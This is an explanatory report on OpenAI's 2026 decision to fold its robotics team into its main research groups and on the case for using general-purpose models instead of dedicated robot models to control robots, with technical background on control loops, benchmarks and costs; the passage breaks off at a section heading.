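# OpenAI's bet that general-purpose AI models, not dedicated robot models, should run robots

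## How AI models control robots

OpenAI has dissolved its stand-alone robotics team and moved the staff into its main research and applied groups (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). The company's reason was that its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, now work on robots directly, even though these large models were trained for language, code and images and not built for robots.

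The usual alternative to a general-purpose model is a dedicated robot model, which developers train on robot data to produce robot actions. Both kinds of model can play the same role in a robot's control system.

### From camera image to motor

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The arm has several motorised joints and, at its end, a gripper or hand, which roboticists call the end effector. The motors accept only instructions about joints, such as "turn the elbow to 40 degrees", so some system has to translate the request into instructions of that kind.

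The model starts from an observation, which usually combines the instruction, one or more camera images and the robot's joint angles. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general models on a simulated two-armed robot. Each observation contained three colour images (one from the head and one from each wrist), the positions of both grippers and the angles of twelve joints.

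The observation goes to a policy, which turns it into the robot's next action. The policy can be a page of hand-written code, a small neural network or GPT-6 Astra. For the cup, the first action might be "move the open gripper to a point 10 cm above the cup, facing straight down". This is called an end-effector target. Three numbers set the gripper's position, three set its orientation and one sets how far it opens.

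The next step is inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles that put the gripper at the target. Take a simplified arm that moves only in a vertical plane and has two segments of length L = 30 cm, joined at an elbow. To reach a target at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle e that satisfies d² = 2L²(1 + cos e). For a point on the shelf 30 cm out and 30 cm up from the shoulder, cos e is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The arm can reach this point with the first segment flat and the second pointing up, or with the first pointing up and the second flat. It cannot reach a target more than 60 cm from the shoulder. Real arms have more joints and more complicated equations, but this step is still geometry and involves no learning. Some policies skip it because they output joint angles directly.

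Software then plans a path from the present joint angles to the new ones and divides it into small steps. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the arm received 25 of these joint commands a second. If the model requested an unreachable point, the software returned an error message and the arm stayed still. After an accepted move, the cameras took new pictures, and the next observation included the distance between the requested position and the one the gripper had reached. The loop repeated as the policy lowered the gripper, closed it, lifted the object, carried it and let go. The repetition matters because first estimates are often wrong. The models in this test had no depth sensor and had to judge distances from flat images.

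### Why motor control is fast and planning can be slow

A plan to pick up a cup, carry it over and set it down stays valid for many seconds, but the cup can slip out of the gripper in a fraction of a second. A controller that checks the scene only every five seconds is too slow to keep it from falling.

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly a model must choose a robot's actions. People took two to four seconds to carry out the kitchen instructions in the study, and the researchers did not want the robot to be much slower. They concluded that it had to choose at least three actions a second (3 Hz). Other delays in the system left the model less than 100 milliseconds to compute each action. Large language models usually take much longer.

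Roboticists have therefore tended to split the work between two systems, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast and slow thinking. "System 1" is usually a trained policy that produces actions at high frequency. "System 2" is usually a language model with vision that interprets the scene and selects the robot's next step. Part of OpenAI's bet is that one general model can do both jobs.

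### How the division of labour changed

In 2022 the split was strict. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose among skills that the robot had already learned. The team defined 551 of them, each a short action such as picking up a particular object. At every step SayCan gave each available skill a value:

value of a skill = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds, given the current scene)

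The language model supplied the first probability, and a separately trained network supplied the second. If the instruction was to put a cup on a shelf, the language model might rate "pick up the cup" highest. But if no cup was in view, the second probability for that skill would be close to zero, and "find the cup" would have the highest product. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, and the process repeated until the top choice was "done".

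On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, it planned correctly 81% of the time and completed the task 60% of the time, so the change of room hurt the robot's movement much more than its planning. The gap was wider with drawers, where SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third of them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls this the dexterity problem and considers it the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks.

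A year later, Google researchers had the large model produce the movements as well. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started from vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The researchers trained these further on the roughly 130,000 demonstrations from the RT-1 project, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. They wrote each action as a string of eight whole numbers so that the model could output it as text. The numbers covered the change in the gripper's position and rotation, its opening, and whether the task was finished. The researchers continued training on web data at the same time, which made the resulting policies generalise better.

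The team named this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA. RT-2 could place an object on a particular number or icon, or pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer, though the robot demonstrations contained no such requests. Its physical skills were limited to those in the demonstrations. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was too big to run on board the robot, so it ran in the cloud and produced one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five commands a second.

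Later VLAs became faster by using a smaller part of the model to generate movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to an "action expert" a tenth of that size. The company trained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. The expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten passes until they form a sequence of 50 actions. The whole process takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

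Robots running π0 can receive 50 commands a second, but the model processes new images only every half second, after the robot has carried out 25 actions. Speeds quoted for robot models can refer to either rate. Other designs separate image processing and action further. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, for example, the vision-language part runs at 10 Hz and the action part at 120 Hz, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

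World action models, or WAMs, start from a different place. The vision-language model inside a VLA has learned mostly from still images with text, and Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that this teaches it what things are and little about how they move. By their account a VLA can take a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, yet fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data never included untying. Their own model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, builds on a video generator. It predicts the next stretch of video together with the actions that would bring it about:

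P(video, actions | past) = P(video | past) × P(actions | video, past)

The first factor is a forecast of the scene, here the cup rising towards the shelf. The second gives the motor commands that would produce that forecast. A single network learns both. After each chunk of actions, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so forecast errors do not accumulate. "Zero-shot" in the paper's title means attempting a task without training on it or seeing a demonstration.

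Generating video takes a lot of computation, and DreamZero needed a 38-fold speed-up to reach about seven chunks a second. Kadam and Parsa see weaker language understanding and reasoning as the approach's other drawback. They also note that some VLAs now predict future images too, which blurs the boundary between the two approaches.

### Direct, indirect and hybrid control

VLAs and WAMs are both dedicated robot models. A general model can be used at different points in the control loop, and where it is used determines how much one can infer about it from a successful trial.

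Under direct control, the general model chooses every target position or joint angle, with no trained robot policy between it and the robot. To shelve the cup, it writes coordinates above the cup, looks at the new images, writes lower coordinates, closes the gripper, and continues this way until the cup is on the shelf. To enforce direct control strictly, Zhang and colleagues withheld ready-made "pick" and "place" commands, which would have solved part of the task outside the model, but allowed geometric conversion of the targets. Astra can work this way, though Williams notes that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

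The model still needs a harness, the software that supplies camera images, tools, memory and limits on its actions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the harness kept the full text of each attempt but only the two latest sets of images. It also supplied a description of the task and its scoring stages, and general advice such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. The same model might well get a different result with a different harness.

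In indirect control, the general model writes code for the robot, or trains or directs another controller. For the cup, it might write a program that locates the cup in the image, computes a path and closes the gripper on contact. The program then runs without the model, at whatever speed the motors need. Zhang and colleagues had Astra play a simulated piano with two robot hands this way. Astra wrote a program that issued 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, and revised it after practice runs. Astra was too slow to choose each of those movements itself. However, a finished program can respond only to events that its code provides for.

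In hybrid control, a general model and a trained robot policy share the work during the task. For example, the general model works out which cup a person means and sends the instruction "pick up the blue cup" to a VLA, which makes the movements. The general model then checks the images and sends the next instruction, "put it on the top shelf". SayCan was an early hybrid. Kadam and Parsa describe a later one, Hi Robot, which turns open-ended requests and spoken-style corrections into short instructions for a π0 controller. In these systems it is harder to tell which model is responsible for a result, because the policy can make up for a vague instruction or fail to carry out a good plan.

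### How researchers measure results

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A score also gives credit for partial progress through stages that the researchers define. For putting a plastic box in a microwave, Black and colleagues awarded one point each for opening the door, picking up the box, putting it inside and closing the door. A robot that completed only the first two stages in every trial would score 50% but have a success rate of zero.

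Scores are useful when tasks are so hard that most success rates are near zero, since they still separate a policy that nearly works from one that fails badly. But they are easy to misread. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero more than doubled the results of leading VLAs on unseen tasks, but those results were average task progress, so the gain in finished tasks could be larger or smaller. On some tasks, a score measures the same thing as a success rate. In one object-lifting task that Zhang and colleagues used, the score is 100 if the object rises at least 10 cm and zero otherwise.

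Researchers run most large comparisons in simulation because trials on real robots are slow and dozens of competing policies are hard to install on the same machine. Real trials can also damage equipment, as unsafe movements did when Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on hardware. Their main benchmark, RoboDojo, has 42 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 attempts at each, or 2,100 attempts for every fully tested model.

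How far simulated results carry over to real robots is less certain. Kadam and Parsa cite one benchmark, SimplerEnv, in which results from simulated copies of real robot setups correlated strongly with real results. They also cite a follow-up to the popular LIBERO benchmark in which the success rates of two VLAs, including π0, fell from above 90% to zero when objects were moved slightly from their training positions.

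Simulation can also hide how slow a model is. In the RoboDojo tests of general models, an attempt ended after 100 calls to the model or a set number of simulation steps. Movements used up steps in proportion to their length, so the time a model spent thinking did not count against it.

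## What OpenAI changed in November 2026

The reorganisation became public on 13 November 2026, when Fortune published Shao's article and OpenAI confirmed the change. Robotics researchers joined the company's main research team, which reports to Chief Research Officer Mark Chen. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the larger Applied organisation under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

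Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many people were involved or the exact date. The change was probably recent, because the company had registered a booth at that week's CoRL, a leading academic robotics conference, in Austin. Fortune found the booth, number 208, empty and without a logo. ifeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) notes that OpenAI also did not say how it would divide money, staff and computing power, or what would happen to its robot data laboratory and prototypes.

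An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company remains committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world. The company is developing its own humanoid, and chief executive Sam Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

### Whether OpenAI "disbanded" the team

The word "disbanded" comes from Fortune. According to Shao, OpenAI confirmed a reorganisation and described it as a sign of commitment to robotics. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, similarly wrote on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open (Zhong, 2026, *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*). Zhong notes that OpenAI had more than 800 openings, so robotics accounted for less than 2% of them.

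The adverts are weak evidence about the researchers, since a company can easily leave old listings online after a reorganisation. They are better evidence about the hardware. On 14 November ifeng still found openings for on-board computing, control software, motors and actuators (the powered units that move a robot's joints). A robot needs all of these whichever model controls it, so the listings are consistent with OpenAI still building one.

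Song (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, contrasts the change with 2020, when OpenAI stopped robotics research altogether. This time the researchers stayed and the work moved with them. Song writes that, judged on the technology alone, OpenAI did not retreat but absorbed the team into its main line of work. OpenAI did disband the separate unit, but the word "disbanded" is misleading if readers take it to mean that OpenAI has given up on robots.

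It is less clear how OpenAI's models will control those robots. When someone on X asked Schnurr whether the company meant to put Astra directly in charge of physical control, he did not answer. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), the job adverts two months earlier had suggested a layered design, in which a large model would plan and a fast low-level system would handle the robot's movements. OpenAI has not said whether the reorganisation changed that design.

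### The first robotics team

OpenAI's interest in robots is older than its language models. Song writes that its research plans in 2016 included a robot that could do basic housework. The company released Gym, a software toolkit for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and followed it a year later with a robot simulator called Roboschool.

The best-known result was Dactyl, a system for controlling a human-like robot hand. In 2018 it learned to turn a block to a requested orientation. In October 2019 OpenAI showed it manipulating a Rubik's Cube.

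The team trained the policy in simulation using automatic domain randomisation, which kept changing the simulated physics, including friction and the weight of objects. A policy that could cope with these variations was more likely to work on the real hand. In the demonstration, researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and disturbed it with a toy giraffe, and the hand made mistakes but could carry on.

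A separate algorithm calculated the turns needed to solve the cube, and Dactyl's trained policy carried them out. Dactyl was a dedicated controller for one difficult physical skill, almost the opposite of what OpenAI now hopes to get from Astra.

OpenAI closed its robotics programme in October 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the programme, discussed the closure publicly in 2021. The Robot Report dates the shutdown to July 2021, probably because the news came out then.

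Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. Language models could learn from an enormous supply of existing text, but robot data had to come from machines that needed space, time and repairs, and data from one robot hand might not transfer to another. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach, but told his interviewer that from the perspective of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-like general AI, "there was actually some components missing". OpenAI focused on language models and training with human feedback, and released ChatGPT two years later.

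That success makes the 2020 decision look far-sighted, but as Song points out, it cannot show that the 2026 decision is also right. OpenAI left robotics in 2020 because robot data was scarce, whereas it reorganised in 2026 because it thought its general models could already do some of the work.

### How OpenAI returned to robotics

OpenAI first returned to robotics as an investor and partner. In March 2023 it led a funding round for 1X, a Norwegian robot maker, and in February 2024 it joined a $675 million round for the humanoid company Figure. Fortune (2024) reported that, under the Figure agreement, OpenAI would build specialised AI models for Figure's robots, probably based on its GPT language models. In a demonstration the following month, a Figure robot held a conversation while it handed over an apple and put away dishes.

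OpenAI's early job advert *Research Engineer, Robotics* describes a team that trained models for "our partners' robots". The company soon wanted its own hardware. In November 2024 it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led Meta's augmented-reality glasses team, to run robotics and consumer hardware, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project*. By January 2025 it was advertising for engineers to work on sensors, gearboxes and motors.

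Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 and said it would develop its own robot AI. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that the AI and hardware had to be developed together. Song sees a practical problem behind the split. The model company needs data to improve its model, but the robot maker collects that data and sees every failure.

OpenAI began collecting its own data the same month. Its San Francisco laboratory grew more than fourfold in a year and employed about 100 data collectors, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the laboratory comes from a January 2026 Business Insider investigation. According to ifeng's account of it, staff worked in three shifts and used 3D-printed hand controllers to guide robot arms through household tasks while cameras recorded the scene.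 Early tasks were as simple as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later ones included folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. The laboratory had one humanoid-like machine, but most of the data came from the arms.

This was a direct attempt to fix the shortage Zaremba had described. Dedicated robot models usually learn from recordings like these, so the laboratory is now the investment with the least certain purpose. ifeng suggests that OpenAI could use it to test general models on real robots, but the company has not announced such a plan.

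### Expansion in 2026

For most of 2026 OpenAI's robotics effort seemed to be growing. In January the company asked US manufacturers for proposals to supply parts for robots, consumer devices and data centres, without saying how much it would spend (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026)). It also planned a second data laboratory in Richmond, California. Kalinowski resigned in March over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, but the hiring continued.

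On 31 May Altman announced on X that OpenAI Robotics was recruiting. He said the team had grown out of research on world simulation led by Aditya Ramesh. That research programme had also absorbed the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The first robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure, and in the long run Altman wanted everyone to have a personal robot.

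On 19 September, Huxiu searched OpenAI's careers site for "robotics" and found 27 openings, up from 11 in May. Besides researchers, the company wanted a gear designer, supply-chain and manufacturing staff, and a lawyer for the robotics business. Some jobs paid a base salary of up to $500,000. One advert said "We're a growing hardware company", and another, *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, asked for someone to get the company's actuators ready for production. Schnurr's figure of 15 in November might mean OpenAI had cut or filled some of these jobs, or he may have counted differently.

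GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, in the middle of this expansion. Williams reports that the following week Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, posted a video of the model using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. So at least one person in robotics was trying out the general model about two months before the reorganisation became public.

### How old the team was

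News reports date the rebuilt team differently because they count from different events. Fortune counts from 2024, the year of the Figure partnership and the return of a dedicated group. A job advert from that period offered applicants the chance to be "one of the first members of the team" (OpenAI). The Decoder counts from January 2025, when OpenAI was openly recruiting for its own hardware.

Song's figure of 166 days runs from Altman's post on 31 May to the Fortune article on 13 November. Song describes the post as the team's first public appearance but also calls the team newly founded, which is misleading because the data laboratory had already been open for more than a year by then. The team may not have ended on 13 November either, since OpenAI has not given a date. 2024 is the most useful starting point for judging how much work the reorganisation affected.

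### The financial explanation

OpenAI said it reorganised because Astra and other general models had proved directly useful for robots, whereas at the start of 2026 its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he would read the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem. An Nvidia study published in October also made OpenAI's explanation more plausible to outsiders, because Astra beat dedicated robot models in simulation.

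Others also see a financial motive. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, finds it understandable that OpenAI would consolidate its research while cutting costs before a stock market listing. Song thinks technical progress and financial pressure may both have contributed. OpenAI has not publicly given cost as a reason, so the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

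OpenAI was under pressure at the time. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It was seeking new funding and preparing for a possible listing in early 2027. Management had also told staff to drop "side quests". Shao says Altman gave that order in 2025, while Song describes a similar message in March 2026 from Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business. These may have been two occasions.

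Sora was the most prominent project OpenAI cut. The company announced its end in March 2026, when AI companies were short of computing power and Sora was using a lot of it (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*). An April report, *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI*, cites an estimate that Sora was losing $1 million a day in computing costs. The report also covers OpenAI for Science, a research group that the company absorbed into "other research teams", much as it later did with robotics.

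But the Sora decision doesn't fit well with a simple cost-cutting explanation. OpenAI told Axios that Sora's researchers would continue their work on world simulation "to advance robotics". So robotics was among the work OpenAI protected when it made cuts in March, and robotics hiring went up afterwards.

In late 2025, Altman had already discussed spinning off the robotics and consumer-hardware divisions as two companies that could raise their own money, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026. OpenAI rejected the plan because it might have had to keep both companies on its balance sheet, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Discussed Spinoff of Robotics, Consumer-Hardware Divisions* (2026). A parent company generally has to include the losses of any business it controls in its own accounts, so even if the spin-offs had raised outside money, OpenAI's reported losses might not have looked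 any better to investors.

The spin-off talks took place well before Astra's release, so outsiders did not simply invent the concern about the cost of robotics to explain the November decision. But the talks do not show that this concern caused the decision, and OpenAI kept hiring for robotics for months after it rejected the spin-off plan.

Salaries alone are also too small to explain much. A loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter is about $118 million a day. If each of the 100 data collectors cost OpenAI an illustrative $100,000 a year, closing the laboratory would save $10 million a year in staff costs, equal to about two hours of losses. OpenAI also says it reassigned its robotics researchers, so it still pays their salaries.

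OpenAI could more plausibly save computing power. Its researchers must apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and those who did not work on large language models often had their requests refused or received too little, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a report from early 2026. In the same report, Mark Chen defended the company's research, pointing to its work on long-term questions beyond any single product. If Astra can control robots, OpenAI may not need to train a separate large model for them, and the robotics researchers can benefit from training runs the company is already paying for.

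The technical and financial explanations therefore support each other. OpenAI can save that computing power only if its general models are good enough, and a company losing this much money has a strong reason to want to believe they are. OpenAI has not published figures for robotics computing before and after November, which would help show whether the technical or the financial reason mattered more.

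## The case for general models

During 2026, OpenAI changed its plan from building on video models such as Sora to applying its general models directly to robots.

### The video route

To show a cup tipping off a shelf, a video generator has to predict roughly how the cup will fall, which requires some implicit knowledge of how objects move. Shao gives this as the reason Sora looked useful for robotics. Huxiu, without naming a source, describes a plan in which a Sora-style model would first learn physical intuition from video, and OpenAI would then distil that into a robot policy. Distilling usually means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does.

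This was a reasonable response to the shortage of robot data that had helped end OpenAI's first robotics programme. Video records a huge number of physical events, and a small distilled policy could have run fast enough to control motors. A video of a hand lifting a cup contains no motor commands, so OpenAI would still have needed some robot recordings, but its data laboratory was already making them. Other companies had the same idea. Tech Brew called the switch to world simulation for robots a common move among video AI companies, and NVIDIA built DreamZero on a video generator.

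OpenAI seems to have kept to this plan until at least the end of May, when Altman was still presenting the robotics team as a product of world simulation research. Astra came out in September, so the researchers probably changed their minds within a few months. The reason OpenAI gave is that general models worked, which leaves open whether video models would have worked too.

### "No longer a special problem"

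Guanya Shi suggested that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" and compared it to coding, legal and financial tools, which all run on the same few frontier models. A company that sells a legal tool adds documents, search and checks to a general model, but it doesn't usually train a legal model from scratch. On this view, a robot needs cameras, software that converts targets into joint angles, and limits on dangerous movements, but not its own model, so OpenAI doesn't need a separate team to train one.

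Shi was describing what he thinks OpenAI believes, and he may not share that view. The comparison also has a weakness, because a lawyer can check a draft before sending it, while a robot's mistake, such as dropping a glass, can do damage before anyone can correct it.

### Knowledge from outside robotics

Robotics can be just another application of a general model only if what the model learns elsewhere carries over to robots. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) explains how this might happen. Vision and language skills help a model recognise objects and understand the request, and planning lets it split the job into steps. Because it can write code and use tools, it can operate a robot through software. It can also change its approach after a failure, which is especially important according to the essay. The essay reports that the Anthropic team that has tested Claude on robot dogs and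 drones also thinks general ability spills over into robot control without special training.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra is consistent with the case for general models, though it has no robot results. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, against 83.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. Williams writes that people began to wonder about robots after seeing OpenAI's 3D models, which included a house and a car transmission.

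Thijs Simonian's video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge soon gave them an example. He supplied brushes, a reference image and a robot arm that cost a few hundred dollars. Astra reviewed each finished painting through a camera, then adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes for the next one. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) describes crooked lines in the first painting, a recognisable outline in the second, and clearer towers and cables after that. 徐 counts four attempts, while Williams counts five.

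The improvement from one painting to the next is interesting because nobody retrained the model in between. But painting is a forgiving task for a slow robot. The paper stays still, Astra can make each stroke slowly, and a stroke that lands a few millimetres off rarely ruins the picture. The video was also a demonstration by an OpenAI employee, with no count of successes and failures.

Xu Huazhe, who runs a robotics company and teaches at Tsinghua University, described a harder case in 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, a podcast interview. His group split the end of a flower's stem and asked Astra to put the flower in a vase. The two halves of the stem spread apart and caught on the rim, and Astra pinched them together before pushing the stem in. When its arm bumped into a table, it inferred that the table was higher than expected and lifted the hand.

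Xu thinks Astra can turn reasoning into movement in a way earlier robot and language models could not. He credits mainly its understanding of three-dimensional space, and he limits the claim to tasks where the scene doesn't change quickly. These examples are anecdotal, but they are closer to ordinary manipulation than the painting is.

### Money and computing power

The companies that build general models also have much larger budgets. 徐 writes that robotics companies are far behind them in money, computing power and staff. NEURA, a German robot maker, announced funding of up to $1.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI loses that much about every 12 days at the rate reported for the third quarter.

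Much of OpenAI's spending goes to running its products, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in training budgets. Still, programmers, lawyers and other customers already help pay for training a general model, and using it for robots adds little cost. A company that trains a dedicated robot model has to recover the whole training cost from robots.

The difference in computing power may shrink. Huxiu reports that Figure, OpenAI's former partner, plans to train robot models on up to 100,000 graphics processors with the data-centre company Nscale. Figure may end up using fewer, but a company with close to that many would not be short of computing power.

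### Better robots from a new model

To improve a dedicated robot model, its developers usually have to collect more data and retrain it. Owners of robots that run on a general model can switch to a better one as soon as another company releases it. The best evidence that this works comes from an Nvidia project.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Shi co-authored, describes an agent that writes, runs and debugs robot programs. A general model writes a Python program using ready-made functions that locate objects, suggest grasps and plan movements. ASPIRE logs the inputs and outputs of each function call, along with images from before and after it. If the program fails, the model can look for the call that caused the problem.

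In one simulated household task, the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The log showed that the program kept sending the robot to a point too close to the table edge, which the path planner rejected as a collision risk. The model rewrote the program to try other angles, and the robot picked up the radio. Once a second agent has reproduced a successful repair like this, ASPIRE turns it into a written "skill" that the model can consult in later tasks. ASPIRE can also generate several different programs for a difficult task, keep the best ones and revise them, a method the researchers call evolutionary search.

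The team first ran ASPIRE on Claude Opus 4.6. They switched to OpenAI's Astra the day it was released and kept the rest of the system. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that the switch raised scores on all the benchmarks to about 99% overnight.

LIBERO-Pro, the largest of these benchmarks, varies simulated tabletop tasks by moving the objects or changing the instructions. On three of its four task groups, Opus 4.6 had succeeded 62% of the time, or 72% with evolutionary search. Astra, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 reached 96–99% without it. Fan's figure is therefore about right for LIBERO-Pro, though Astra succeeded 96% of the time on two household tasks from another benchmark. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) attributes a 99% average across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks to the overnight switch to Astra, but Lu and colleagues report that average for Opus 5.5.

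The researchers changed only the model, so it must account for the improvement. The newer models also found new strategies. One task was to get an upright book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a hand holding the book upright. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck every time. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of trials. Astra rolled it flat, dropped it and pushed, which worked in 22%.

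Not every release helps every robot. On ten LIBERO-Pro tasks with moved objects, GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family as Astra, succeeded 15% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 59% of the time. But a newer model can be both better and cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 98.8% at about $12 a task, compared with 91% at $60 for Opus 5. NVIDIA's project page, *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, lists Google's Gemini models among those tested in the same setup, so a robot owner would not have to depend on one supplier.

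ASPIRE also uses indirect control, which limits how far its results support OpenAI's bet. The model writes the program, while software that people wrote in advance handles much of the perception, grasping and path planning. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this software restricts what the robot can do. So a 99% success rate in ASPIRE doesn't show that Astra could replace a trained policy in a task that needs fast, continuous corrections.

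ASPIRE also practised each task, debugging its program on 15 layouts before the test on 50 others. The practice layouts included the same kind of change as the test. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, describes up to three replays per practice layout, or 45 per task. ASPIRE did much worse without this practice. With Opus 4.6 and only the skills saved from other tasks, it succeeded in 31% of attempts at new, longer tasks.

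Debugging is also easier in simulation, where software can reset the scene and check the result. On a real two-armed robot, Astra used ASPIRE to solve a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The estimated cost of each completed turn fell from $16.85 to $2.89 as Astra wrote down what it had learned about holding and turning the cube. A person gave it initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts. Astra was slow, but it used existing tools and its own notes, whereas OpenAI's Dactyl had needed a policy trained specially for its hand.

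Other tests favour newer general models. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that newer general models usually score higher on the same real robot arms. Language models held the top two places in late November in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index of robot-control benchmarks.

### Forecasts from the robot industry

Some people in the industry expect this to continue. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. According to 徐, Wang said a GPT model had controlled a robot that found colours on a palette, changed paint and washed its brushes, though Unitree had not trained the model. He thought robots might be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He also said GPT-7, which he expects in 2027, might solve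 robot intelligence outright.

In August Wang said general-purpose robots were two to three years away. Astra then came out, and in October he said one to two years. Astra clearly impressed him, but an estimate that changes this much after one release is not very firm. Unitree is also known mainly for its hardware, and would probably sell more robots if another company supplied good AI for them.

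Zhu Zheng has less to gain from such a prediction. He co-founded 极佳视界, which develops world models, and he said in September that language-model companies might well "eat" companies like his within one to two years. Researchers are divided, according to the investor Chen Zhe, who described a survey of more than 100 of them at IROS, a large robotics conference, soon after Astra's release. About a third thought that language models would eventually solve everything, while the largest group expected general and dedicated models to be used together.

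### The Bitter Lesson

The broadest argument for general models comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that when researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, it often helps at first, but progress then levels off. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually do better. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

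In chess, many researchers tried to give computers a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, though learning from self-play was also important. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Supporters of general models expect the same in robotics. Roboticists have written lists of skills, separated planning from movement and designed models around particular robot arms. A general model trained with far more computation might make much of that work unnecessary. Fan calls the effect of better models on ASPIRE the "Physical Bitter Lesson".

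But dedicated robot models also learn from data, and their developers can give them more data and computing power too. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robot learning is "falling to The Bitter Lesson". He expects it to develop as language models did, with large-scale training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, though in simulation. If he is right, Sutton's lesson could support dedicated models as much as general ones.

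Sutton argues for general methods, which are different from general-purpose models. The chess system that beat Kasparov used a general method, search, but it had special hardware and software and was built only to play chess. ASPIRE fits Sutton's argument only in part. It searches through programs by trial and error, as he would recommend, but it depends on robot functions that people designed.

I think the economic argument is the stronger one for OpenAI. Its general models will keep getting more computing power whether or not anyone uses them in robots. How much that helps robots depends on how much of what they need models can learn from text, code and images. If models can learn to handle contact forces and split-second corrections only from robot data, more general training will eventually stop helping much, and it will be worth paying for robot data.

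## The case for dedicated robot models

Companies that train dedicated robot models expect robot data to remain worth paying for. They argue that text and images contain very little about contact, force and timing, and that a robot needs a small, fast model, preferably one that runs on the robot itself. They also point out that companies with robots at work collect data nobody else has.

OpenAI has also backed dedicated robot models. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, lists OpenAI among its supporters, alongside Jeff Bezos and several venture capital firms.

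### What text and images leave out

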